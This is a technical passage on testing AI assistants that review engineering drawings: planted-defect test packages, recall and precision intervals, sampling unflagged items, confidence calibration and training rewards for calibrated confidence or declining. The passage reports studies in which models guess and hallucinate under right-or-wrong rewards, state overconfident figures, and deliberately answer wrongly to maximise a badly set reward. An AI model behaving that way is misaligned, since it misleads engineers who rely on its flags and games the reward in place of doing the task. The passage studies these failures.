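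The test also needs correct designs. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design computer chips, has 48 defective designs in eight families, a repaired version of each, and eight other correct designs. Its automatic checks rejected 43 of the 48 defective designs and none of the 56 correct ones. These were the benchmark's own checks, not an AI reviewer, but pairing each defective design with a repaired version would work well for design review too. If an assistant raises the same flag on both versions, the defect did not cause the flag.

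The assistant then reviews the test packages using the same version, settings and time limit as in daily work. Whoever configures it does not see the packages, and its instructions do not mention planted defects.

Testers should save all the assistant's flags, including any that the software discards before an engineer would see them. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that discarding doubtful flags can raise precision while leaving no record of the real defects among them. Suppose a filter keeps 10 of the 30 flags in the 400-item example, and 8 of those 10 are right. Precision rises from 40% to 80%, but recall falls from 60% to 40%.

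### Judging every flag

Engineers must judge each flag, because a flag that matches no planted defect may still point to a real one. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that look for defects in app interfaces. Only 10.0% of one agent's reports and 7.9% of another's matched a planted defect. Some of the rest could still have been correct, because the apps also had defects that nobody had planted. The researchers therefore examined 20 unmatched reports from each agent to see how many described real defects. A firm with 30 flags per package can examine all of them rather than a sample.

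Competent people will disagree about some flags. When three experienced developers labelled 60 of the comments in the test by Pereira and colleagues, pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the labels. At least two engineers should therefore judge each flag independently, without knowing which defects the testers planted, and a third should settle disagreements. Writing down in advance what a correct flag must mention also helps. In *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a human reviewer with reference answers agreed with the automatic scoring on 95.6% of 90 responses to questions about drawings.

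Even a few wrong labels can distort measured recall, because sound items greatly outnumber defects. Suppose the engineers wrongly mark 8 of the 362 sound, unflagged items as defective. That is only about 2% of those items, but it raises the number of supposed defects from 20 to 28 and lowers measured recall from 60% to 43%.

If engineers compile the list of known defects by looking only where the assistant raised flags, the list will leave out every defect the assistant missed. For an assistant that found 12 defects and missed 8, measured recall would be 100% instead of 60%. Engineers can later use their judgments of whether each flag was correct to check whether the assistant's stated confidence is calibrated.

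### Reporting results by type, with intervals

Suppose the 20 defects in the 400-item example are of three types. The last column gives a 95% interval for each recall, calculated with the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions from small samples.

| Defect type | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value on one sheet | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Conflict between sheets | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
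| Missing item | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
| All defects | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |

The overall 60% does not describe any of the three types well. An engineer with this table would know to search for missing items without relying on the assistant, although four cases are too few to show that it always misses them. Testers should also report an interval for precision, which for 12 correct flags out of 30 is 25% to 58%. They need about 90 independent defects of a given type to estimate a recall near 60% to within ten percentage points.

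These intervals are right only if the defects are independent. Ten errors in one drawing set share the same drafting style and image quality, so an assistant that struggles with one may struggle with all ten. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* deals with this by resampling whole papers instead of single errors. It draws papers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the detection rate 2,000 times, once for each new sample. The spread of the results gives the interval. On astrophysics papers, a specialised reviewing system called Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors (±6.2 points), and GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt caught 61.3% (±6.6 points). On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. In design review, the natural unit to resample would be the drawing set or the project.

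Repeated runs on the same case are not independent either. Kwon compared two versions of a code reviewer on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each version three times per piece. The first version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and the second in 14 of 24. An ordinary significance test, which treats the 24 runs as separate cases, gives p = 0.017. But most pieces of code produced the same result in all three runs, so the extra runs added little information. The first version did better on five pieces of code and tied on three. If the two versions were equally good, the probability that all five differences would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Kwon estimated that the comparison needed 12 to 25 cases, and running the same eight more often would not have made up for the missing ones.

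Repeated runs do show how much an assistant's output varies by chance, which matters to an engineer who will run it only once.

### What drawing benchmarks found in 2026

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how well a model will perform on drawings. In most of them, the model answers questions that direct it to a particular part or feature of a drawing. A review assistant has to choose what to examine, so its recall may be lower than these scores suggest.

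*MechVQA* (Kou et al., May 2026) found that models read mechanical drawings better than they judged them. GPT-5 answered 93% of questions about text and tables correctly, but only 71% of those about anomalies, some of which were planted. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 98% and 78%. A much smaller model the researchers trained for mechanical drawings scored 87% on anomalies, but only 64% on questions that required matching different views of a part. The general models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

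LED-BENCH, from October 2026, has 377 questions on 107 large drawings and counts an answer as right only if everything essential in it is correct. The best of the 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65%. Performance varied by field, so a result from one discipline is weak evidence about another. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, answered 57% of mechanical questions correctly but only 35% of architectural and 32% of transport questions.

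Li and colleagues also sorted a sample of wrong answers by where the reasoning failed. Only 12% came from misreading a number, symbol or other local detail. In 17%, the model read a detail correctly but attached it to the wrong object. The largest group, 47%, came from mistaking relations, such as which parts connect or which views correspond. In the remaining 23%, the model went wrong when combining the evidence or doing the final calculation. When an assistant flags a problem, it can therefore quote a value from the drawing accurately and still be wrong about what that value belongs to.

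The LED-BENCH scores pool three runs of every question, which makes 1,131 answers per model. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points if every answer is treated as independent, but more than 9 if each drawing is treated as a single case. The real uncertainty probably lies in between, so small gaps between models mean little.

The newest models read drawings far better. In *CivilCADBench*, from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93–95% of multiple-choice questions about civil engineering drawings, both for single sheets and for whole sets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69–76%. LED-BENCH did not include GPT-6 Astra, which would probably have scored well above 53%.

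GPT-6 Astra was much worse at working out what a drawing should contain after a change. Given an existing sheet and new parameters, it removed 82% of the outdated values but wrote only 48% of the changed values correctly, which suggests that it usually identified what the change affected and then miscalculated the result. In one task, a bar in a bridge support became longer. The model recalculated some of the reinforcement correctly, but it gave another bar a length of 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm and left a further one unchanged, so all the totals were wrong. An assistant built on such a model may be better at detecting that a schedule is out of date than at confirming that a revised one is right. CivilCADBench does not test whether a structure is strong enough or complies with a code.

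Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Li and colleagues gave four models enlarged sections of each drawing as well as the whole sheet, average accuracy rose from 36% to 49%. Having the model first pick out likely regions and then reread them helped with architectural and transport drawings but lowered accuracy on mechanical ones from 44% to 36%. Mankodiya and colleagues found that tools for extracting text and layout raised scores for spotting conflicts between drawings and specifications by about 21 points, but slightly lowered scores for checking notes against the objects they point to. A firm therefore has to test the assistant as installed, and test it again when the supplier changes the model or the tools. Finding out what engineers catch with the assistant's help takes a separate trial with people.

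### Checking unflagged items in daily use

In daily use there is no list of known defects. Engineers judge the flags as they work, which gives precision, the share of flags that are correct. To estimate misses, someone also has to examine a random sample of the items the assistant didn't flag.

Suppose an auditor checks a random 60 of the 370 unflagged items in the 400-item example and finds no defects. If a share *r* of unflagged items is defective, the probability that *n* random items are all sound is about (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *r* is close to 3 / *n*, which is the 95% upper bound on *r*. For 60 items, the bound is 5%. Because the sample covers a sizeable part of the unflagged items, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 16 defects among the 370 items, or 4.3%. The clean sample is therefore compatible with perfect recall, but also with a recall of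 43%, or 12 of 28 defects caught.

The example package has 8 defects among its 370 unflagged items. If an auditor checks 60 of those items at random, the first defect falls outside the sample with probability 310/370, the second then does with probability 309/369, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives 0.24, so the auditor will miss all 8 defects about one time in four. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to check about 115 items.

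All this assumes that the auditor recognises every defect in the sample. Kwon found no false claims among 178 but declined to present the corresponding bound as a limit on the true error rate, partly because the judging might have been incomplete. Unaided developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment typically found half of the planted issues. If an auditor also catches only half, checking 60 items gives about as much information as checking 30 perfectly. The upper bound doubles to 10%, and if the assistant missed 8 defects in a package, the audit finds none of them about half the time. Planting a few defects in the audit sample shows how many the auditor catches.

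Small audits become informative when a firm combines them. Suppose it checks 60 unflagged items in each of ten similar packages and finds 13 defects among the 600. If the packages contain 3,700 unflagged items in total, that rate suggests about 80 missed defects. If engineers confirmed 120 flags in the same packages, estimated recall is 120 / (120 + 80), or 60%. The interval should again treat each package as a unit, because the misses may cluster in one or two packages.

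The firm can sample more heavily where a miss would be dangerous, such as connections that carry large loads, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should also take separate samples of the items the assistant examined and the items it never opened. A missed defect in an examined item is an error of reading or judgment, while one in an unopened item may only mean that the assistant ran out of time or had no check for it.

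## Attaching a confidence that matches how often flags are right

At the 40% precision in the 400-item example, an engineer with 30 flags can expect about 12 to be right, but can't tell which 12 from precision alone. A calibrated confidence on each flag helps identify them if it also discriminates, meaning that right flags tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

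The four common ways to get a confidence figure from a finished model are to ask the model for one, read its token probabilities, repeat the review and count how often the results agree, or have a second model check each flag. With any of them, a firm usually has to correct the figures against logged outcomes before engineers can take them literally.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability with each flag. This adds only a few words of output and works with any model, including commercial ones that hide their internal calculations. Tan and colleagues' power grid reviewer gets its confidences this way and uses 0.6 as the cut-off for reporting a violation. They tuned that cut-off on their 12 test drawings, which are far too few to show how often a violation reported with 0.6 confidence is real.

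Models differ widely in how well they answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest. Scores generally improved with larger models and longer reasoning.

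The closest evidence to design review comes from digital hardware. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models judge whether modules of circuit-description code met their specifications. The models that reasoned at length were well calibrated. Those that answered in under 100 tokens (short pieces of text) reported near-certainty but were wrong on a sixth to a third of the modules. Gemma 4 31B stated full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and got 79% right.

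Part of this may come from the order of the output. Mahmud's standard instructions asked for the verdict first, then the confidence, then the reason, so a model without hidden reasoning had to state its confidence before working through the logic. In 15 responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. Instructing three such models to trace the logic step by step before giving a verdict raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 points. An assistant should therefore produce its reasoning first, then the flag, then the confidence.

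When a model reviews drawings, its stated confidence may also barely depend on what it saw. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) took a small vision model's answers to mathematical questions about pictures and replaced its description of each picture with a different one. In about 40% of cases, its confidence hardly changed. When they hid the description and all the reasoning, its confidence went up. Even where the model had written "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases. An assistant like this could report the same confidence whether it read a dimension correctly or misread it.

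*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidences for seeing and reasoning, which would help an engineer decide what to check. It then combines them with a harmonic mean, so 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning give 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45. But if a flag is right only when both steps are right, the probability that it is right can't exceed 0.3, so the combined figure needs correcting too. The separate figures also may not each reflect their own step. Yang and colleagues found that changing the picture description affected the confidence of a model trained this way even less often than it affected the original model's.

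### Stated confidence follows commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence measures. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence before any mention of a later choice. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Across eight models, the ratings predicted this choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

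This gap alone proves little, because if a model gives its answer whenever its confidence exceeds some level, confidence will predict the choice better than correctness, even if it reflects only evidence about the answer. For four models that did not reason before answering, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, internal activity recorded just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66.

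*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the internal signal behind the confidence they state. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which most buyers of a review assistant don't have.

In Kumaran's tests with quiz and exam questions, stated confidence did contain some information about correctness. But a 90% confidence on a flag may largely reflect how ready the model was to report it, which the engineer already knows from seeing the flag.

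### Reading token probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether an item is defective, the software can read off the probability of "yes". This requires almost no extra computing, but many commercial services do not release the probabilities.

In Kumaran's four non-reasoning models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in vision models, where the highest token probability was usually the best-calibrated signal and stated confidence typically had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.65. The advantage disappears in models that reason before answering, where stated confidence did better in four of Kumaran's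 seven comparisons. The reasoning has largely settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the last token has a probability near 1 even when the earlier reasoning was uncertain.

A flag also contains many words, most of them routine. In "the declared maximum should be 0.098, not 0.099", the digits determine whether the flag is right. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, found the same imbalance in code changes written by 14 models. Nearly all tokens had high probabilities, so an average hid the few doubtful ones. The lowest token probability was much better than the average at separating right from wrong bug fixes. It worked less well for changes that answered a reviewer's comment, probably because a comment allows several correct responses. A token can then have a low probability only because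 the model could have written something else equally good.

### Repeating the review

If an assistant reviews a drawing five times and raises the same flag in four of the runs, the agreement is 80%. This method works with any model, but it costs five times as much as a single review, and the software has to match differently worded flags that describe the same defect.

Agreement among a model's repeated verdicts measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Mahmud drew five verdicts per module from each of three commercial models. All five were identical on 93–94% of modules, and taking the majority verdict left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Suppose a model is wrong on 16% of modules and its verdicts split on 7%. Even if it is wrong on every split module, its verdicts are unanimous and wrong on another 9%, and a confidence score based on agreement would be 100% for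 each of those.

Repeating the check will probably reveal more errors if each run uses a different crop of the drawing or a different extract from the standard, because one bad input then can't affect every run.

### Using a second model as verifier

A verifier is a model that receives a flag with its evidence and estimates the probability that the flag is right. It requires one extra model call for each flag, which may take much less computation than repeating the whole review. It cannot find defects that the first model missed.

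A model is a poor check on its own flags within the same conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Calibration was better when the answer appeared as the user's. A firm that has only one model should therefore present each flag to it in a new conversation, as someone else's claim.

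A verifier from a different supplier is less likely to share the first model's mistakes. When Mahmud used two models to judge other models' explanations, each favoured models from its own supplier, by up to 9 points. But a majority vote of three models from different suppliers got 97.4% of modules right, the same as the best single model. The vote may be more useful for exposing disagreements, which Mahmud suggests settling by simulation. If the verifier and the first model receive the same blurred image, they may still misread it in the same way.

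### Recalibrating on logged outcomes

However the assistant produces its confidence figures, a firm can compare them with what engineers found and replace them with more accurate ones. For example, the firm could use a log of 1,000 flags that records the assistant's stated confidence in each flag and whether an engineer found it right or wrong.

| Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Share right | Gap |
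|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 30 points |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 25% | 25 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of flags that are right against the assistant's stated confidence. A calibrated assistant's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie well below it, so the assistant is overconfident. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share right, weighted by the number of flags at each confidence level, which here is 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 = 28 percentage points.

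The simplest correction is binning, which groups flags by stated confidence and gives each group its observed share. The assistant then shows 60% wherever the model stated 90%, 40% for 70%, and 25% for 50%. Before the change, the Brier score is

(180 × 0.1² + 120 × 0.9² + 120 × 0.3² + 180 × 0.7² + 400 × 0.5²) / 1,000 = 0.298.

Afterwards it is

(300 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.25 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 0.219.

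The second score makes the correction look slightly better than it is, because both come from the same flags. A fair test would derive the correction from earlier projects and score it on later ones.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. If *p* is the raw confidence, the corrected confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−(*wp* + *b*)), where the software chooses the *w* and *b* that best fit the outcomes. For this log, *w* is about 3.76 and *b* about −3.00, which turns 90%, 70% and 50% into 60%, 41% and 25%. The curve also corrects confidences that don't appear in the log. For example, it turns 80% into 50%. Platt scaling needs less data than the other methods because it estimates only two numbers, but it fits badly if the true relationship has a different shape.

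Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw confidence should never get a lower corrected one. Where the log breaks this order, the method merges neighbouring groups. For example, if only 66 of the 300 flags stated at 70% had been right, that group's accuracy would be 22%, below the 25% for flags stated at 50%. The method would then give both groups 166 / 700, or about 24%. In this log the order is already correct, so the result is the same as binning. Lin and colleagues chose Platt scaling because binning and isotonic regression have more values to estimate and tend to fit chance patterns in a small log.

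All three methods depend on the log being right. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs from public test sets, and they rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct. When Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements, many of those rejected turned out to be defective, and the rate of wrong rejections fell to 5.9%. An engineering log can contain the same mistake when an engineer dismisses a correct flag. If 30 of the 120 flags logged as wrong in the top group were correct, the corrected figure should be 70% instead of 60%. A second engineer should recheck a sample of both accepted and dismissed flags without seeing the confidence, because it could influence their findings, which are later used to check it.

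### Why calibrated figures can still be useless

In the log, 400 of the 1,000 flags are right. An assistant that put 40% on every flag would have a calibration error of zero, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence scores wouldn't help the engineer decide which flags to check first.

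The Brier score reflects both properties. Giving every flag 40% scores 0.24. The assistant's original figures score 0.298, which is worse, because miscalibration adds 0.079 (the weighted average of the squared gaps) and discrimination subtracts only 0.021. Recalibration removes the 0.079 and leaves 0.219, which is only a little better than giving every flag 40%.

Recalibration cannot improve the order of the flags. The log's AUROC is about 0.66 before and after, because the flags stated at 90% are still at the top and those at 50% are still at the bottom. Even this modest discrimination helps an engineer with time for only 300 of the 1,000 flags, who would find 180 right ones by starting at the top, compared with about 120 by choosing at random.

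A correction can also make the figures less informative. When Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to average token probabilities, some models ended up with nearly the same confidence on every bug fix. So they also counted how many of ten equal confidence bands the corrected figures occupied. The averages filled one to three bands, while the lowest token probability filled five to nine. A low calibration error can hide this loss of spread, so a buyer should also ask the supplier for the AUROC and the spread of the figures.

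### How many outcomes each bin needs

If about half the flags in a bin are right, the 95% margin of error on the observed share is roughly 22 points with 20 outcomes, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Bins near 0% or 100% need fewer outcomes for the same margin. For most purposes, 100 outcomes per bin is a reasonable minimum, because an engineer is unlikely to treat 60% and 65% differently. The 300 outcomes behind the 60% figure give a margin of about 5.5 points.

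These numbers hold only if flags are independent, but flags from one drawing set tend to be right or wrong together. If each set contributes ten flags to a bin and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 100 flags provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

Bins with few outcomes also make a well-calibrated assistant look poorly calibrated. With 20 outcomes in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would show an average gap of about 9 points between its stated confidence and how often its flags are right, through chance alone. Three or four wide bins are therefore better than ten narrow ones until the log is large.

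### Errors that an overall figure hides

An assistant's confidence can be calibrated overall but far off for every type of defect. Suppose the 300 flags that now show 60% include 150 for wrong values on a single sheet, of which 135 were correct, and 150 for conflicts between sheets, of which 45 were correct. The total is still 180 of 300, but flags of the first type were correct 90% of the time and those of the second type 30%. An engineer who relies on 60% will therefore trust flags about values too little and flags about conflicts too much.

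The remedy is to plot a separate reliability diagram for each defect type and, where there are enough outcomes, fit a separate correction. Lin and colleagues did something similar. They used software to group similar code changes and fitted a Platt curve to each group. They required at least 50 to 150 examples per group and used the overall curve or the raw score for changes that belonged to no group. This reduced calibration error, most clearly for changes that answered review comments. Their results came from the best settings found in a search, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller. Design review has an advantage because engineers can define the groups by defect type in advance and understand what each correction covers.

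Rare defect types will take a long time to reach 50 outcomes. Until then, the assistant can use the overall correction, but the firm should record that nobody has checked it for those types.

### What breaks calibration

A correction is specific to one model and one kind of work. Lin and colleagues' results give an idea of how much error a mismatch can add. When they used the lowest token probability with a single Platt curve, calibration error was 4 to 7 points for exact bug fixes, and 13 to 21 points for most models on changes that answered review comments. For the bug fixes, the log used to fit the curve came from the same collection as the test. For the review changes, it came from a different collection, and the researchers had also reworded the test cases. The tasks differed too, so the mismatch may explain only part of the increase.

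Confidence figures fitted in one discipline can be wrong in another simply because the share of defective items differs. With the corrected labels, Farrag's reviewers rejected 99.2% of defective programs and 5.9% of correct ones. At those rates, 94% of rejections are right if half the programs are defective, but only 47% are right if one in 20 is defective, as in the 400-item example. Confidences fitted on test packages full of planted defects will therefore be much too high in ordinary work unless the firm adjusts for the lower defect rate.

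A new edition of a standard can suddenly make a whole class of flags wrong without changing the model's stated confidence. A new model version may use the scale differently, so that a stated 90% no longer means that 60% of flags are right. The corrections in the log would then lower figures that might already be accurate. *ConfidenceBench* shows that a firm can't assume a newer model will be better calibrated, since the recently released Flash-Lite model scored poorly.

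Each log entry should record the model version, discipline and edition of the standard. Before using a new version, the firm can run it on past packages whose flags engineers have already judged, have engineers judge any new flags, and fit a new correction. Once the version is in use, the firm should keep checking whether flags are right as often as their stated confidence implies. If 100 independent flags are shown with 60% confidence, about 60 should be right, give or take 10. If only 45 are right, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the firm should stop showing the 60% until it has refitted the correction.

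## Training the model to state its confidence and to decline

Unlike recalibration, training can make a model better at telling its right flags from its wrong ones. Training also causes some of the overconfidence, because the usual way of training models to reason rewards only right answers.

### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, software gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that declines to answer gets 0, while a guess with chance *p* of being right gets *p* on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher average reward than declining. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward,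 so this training doesn't teach the model to state its confidence accurately.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares most benchmarks to an exam in which students lose nothing by guessing. Under such marking, a model that admits uncertainty ranks below an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

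In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used right-or-wrong rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy on such questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 40 to 46 percentage points.

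### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model give a confidence *q* with each answer. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The first term is the ordinary reward and the second is the squared gap used in the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

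*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For a verdict with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and stating 90% earns 0.27.

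This works only if the penalty is not too large compared with the reward for being right. With the penalty alone, the best expected reward for a verdict with a 60% chance of being right is −0.24, but a model can get 0, the maximum, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty causes a milder version of the same problem. The best expected reward for a verdict with probability *p* of being right becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward on those questions by deliberately answering wrongly.

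Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this happens in practice. They trained three small models on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied text, and reported the most detail for Qwen2.5-3B. With the penalty alone, its accuracy was close to zero on every task. With the doubled penalty, its accuracy on text questions with some sources removed fell from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on one collection of mathematics problems and barely changed on another.

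The reward with the single penalty kept accuracy within about two points of ordinary training on every task. It also gave good calibration on the mathematics problems where the researchers plotted confidence against accuracy, while ordinary training left the model overconfident. But their proof is about the best possible policy, which training is not guaranteed to find. Another reward that their theory classed as safe lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 points on the harder mathematics collection.

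### How much calibration improves

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. It adds a penalty for any gap between the two when the answer is right, and for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With these penalties, the answer confidence that maximizes the model's reward is lower than the true probability that the answer is right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, for example, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 48%. This may help with models that overstate their confidence, but it could make a well-calibrated model too cautious.

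Wang and colleagues found that, before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and were highly confident in many wrong answers. This is an obstacle to training because reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% gets almost no feedback about when 30% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the calibration reward, calibration error fell, but the model became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

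Their remedy is to add a round of supervised training, in which the model imitates examples, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. They choose equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

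The table compares each method with right-or-wrong training of the same model. Calibration error is in percentage points, and each arrow runs from the result with right-or-wrong training to the result with the new method. Familiar tasks are those that resemble the training questions.

| Study and method | Model | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
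|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, calibration reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 37 → 3 | 63.0% → 62.1% | 46 → 21 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| Lee and Lee, calibration reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 40 → 22 | 56.9% → 54.8% | 50 → 20 | 47.6% → 46.0% |
| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 40 → 18 | 56.9% → 56.5% | 50 → 16 | 47.6% → 47.3% |
| Lee and Lee, calibration reward | Llama-8B | 35 → 29 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 53 → 28 | 40.5% → 42.1% |
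| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC | Llama-8B | 35 → 25 | 59.5% → 56.7% | 53 → 19 | 40.5% → 43.3% |
| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | 32 → 15 | 66.6% → 66.1% | 48 → 17 | 47.2% → 51.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, calibration reward | Qwen3-8B | 32 → 14 | 64.2% → 65.3% | 52 → 31 | 43.9% → 44.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, same reward after supervised training | Qwen3-8B | 32 → 9 | 64.2% → 67.2% | 52 → 18 | 43.9% → 45.7% |

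Calibration improved in every row. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about two points, and sometimes rose, but Llama-8B's accuracy on familiar tasks fell by more than seven points under the plain calibration reward. Wang and colleagues also tried the supervised stage with four other reinforcement learning methods, and calibration and discrimination improved with all four.

On unfamiliar tasks, calibration errors of 16 to 31 points remained. Confidence scores could also be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. After RL-ARC training, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of only 0.54 on these tasks, barely better than chance. Design review would be unfamiliar to a model trained on mathematics, so a firm should still check the model's confidence figures against logged outcomes. All these experiments used small models and text questions, and larger models that read drawings may respond differently.

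### Rewarding a decision to decline

A different marking scheme teaches the model when to decline. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A verdict with a 60% chance of being right would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. One with a 90% chance would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

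The scheme comes from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which proposed it for scoring benchmarks. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula yields 3.) The underlying idea of letting a classifier reject doubtful cases goes back at least to a 1970 paper by Chow. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations (plausible false statements) are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

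The calibration reward is the average score over many such exams. Suppose the threshold *t* is random, with low values more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − *t*)), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* exceeds *t*. On average, a right answer then earns 2*q* − *q*², which equals 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². Tan, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a model states calibrated confidence, a firm can choose the threshold after training, whereas training with one fixed *t* teaches the model only whether to answer at that threshold.

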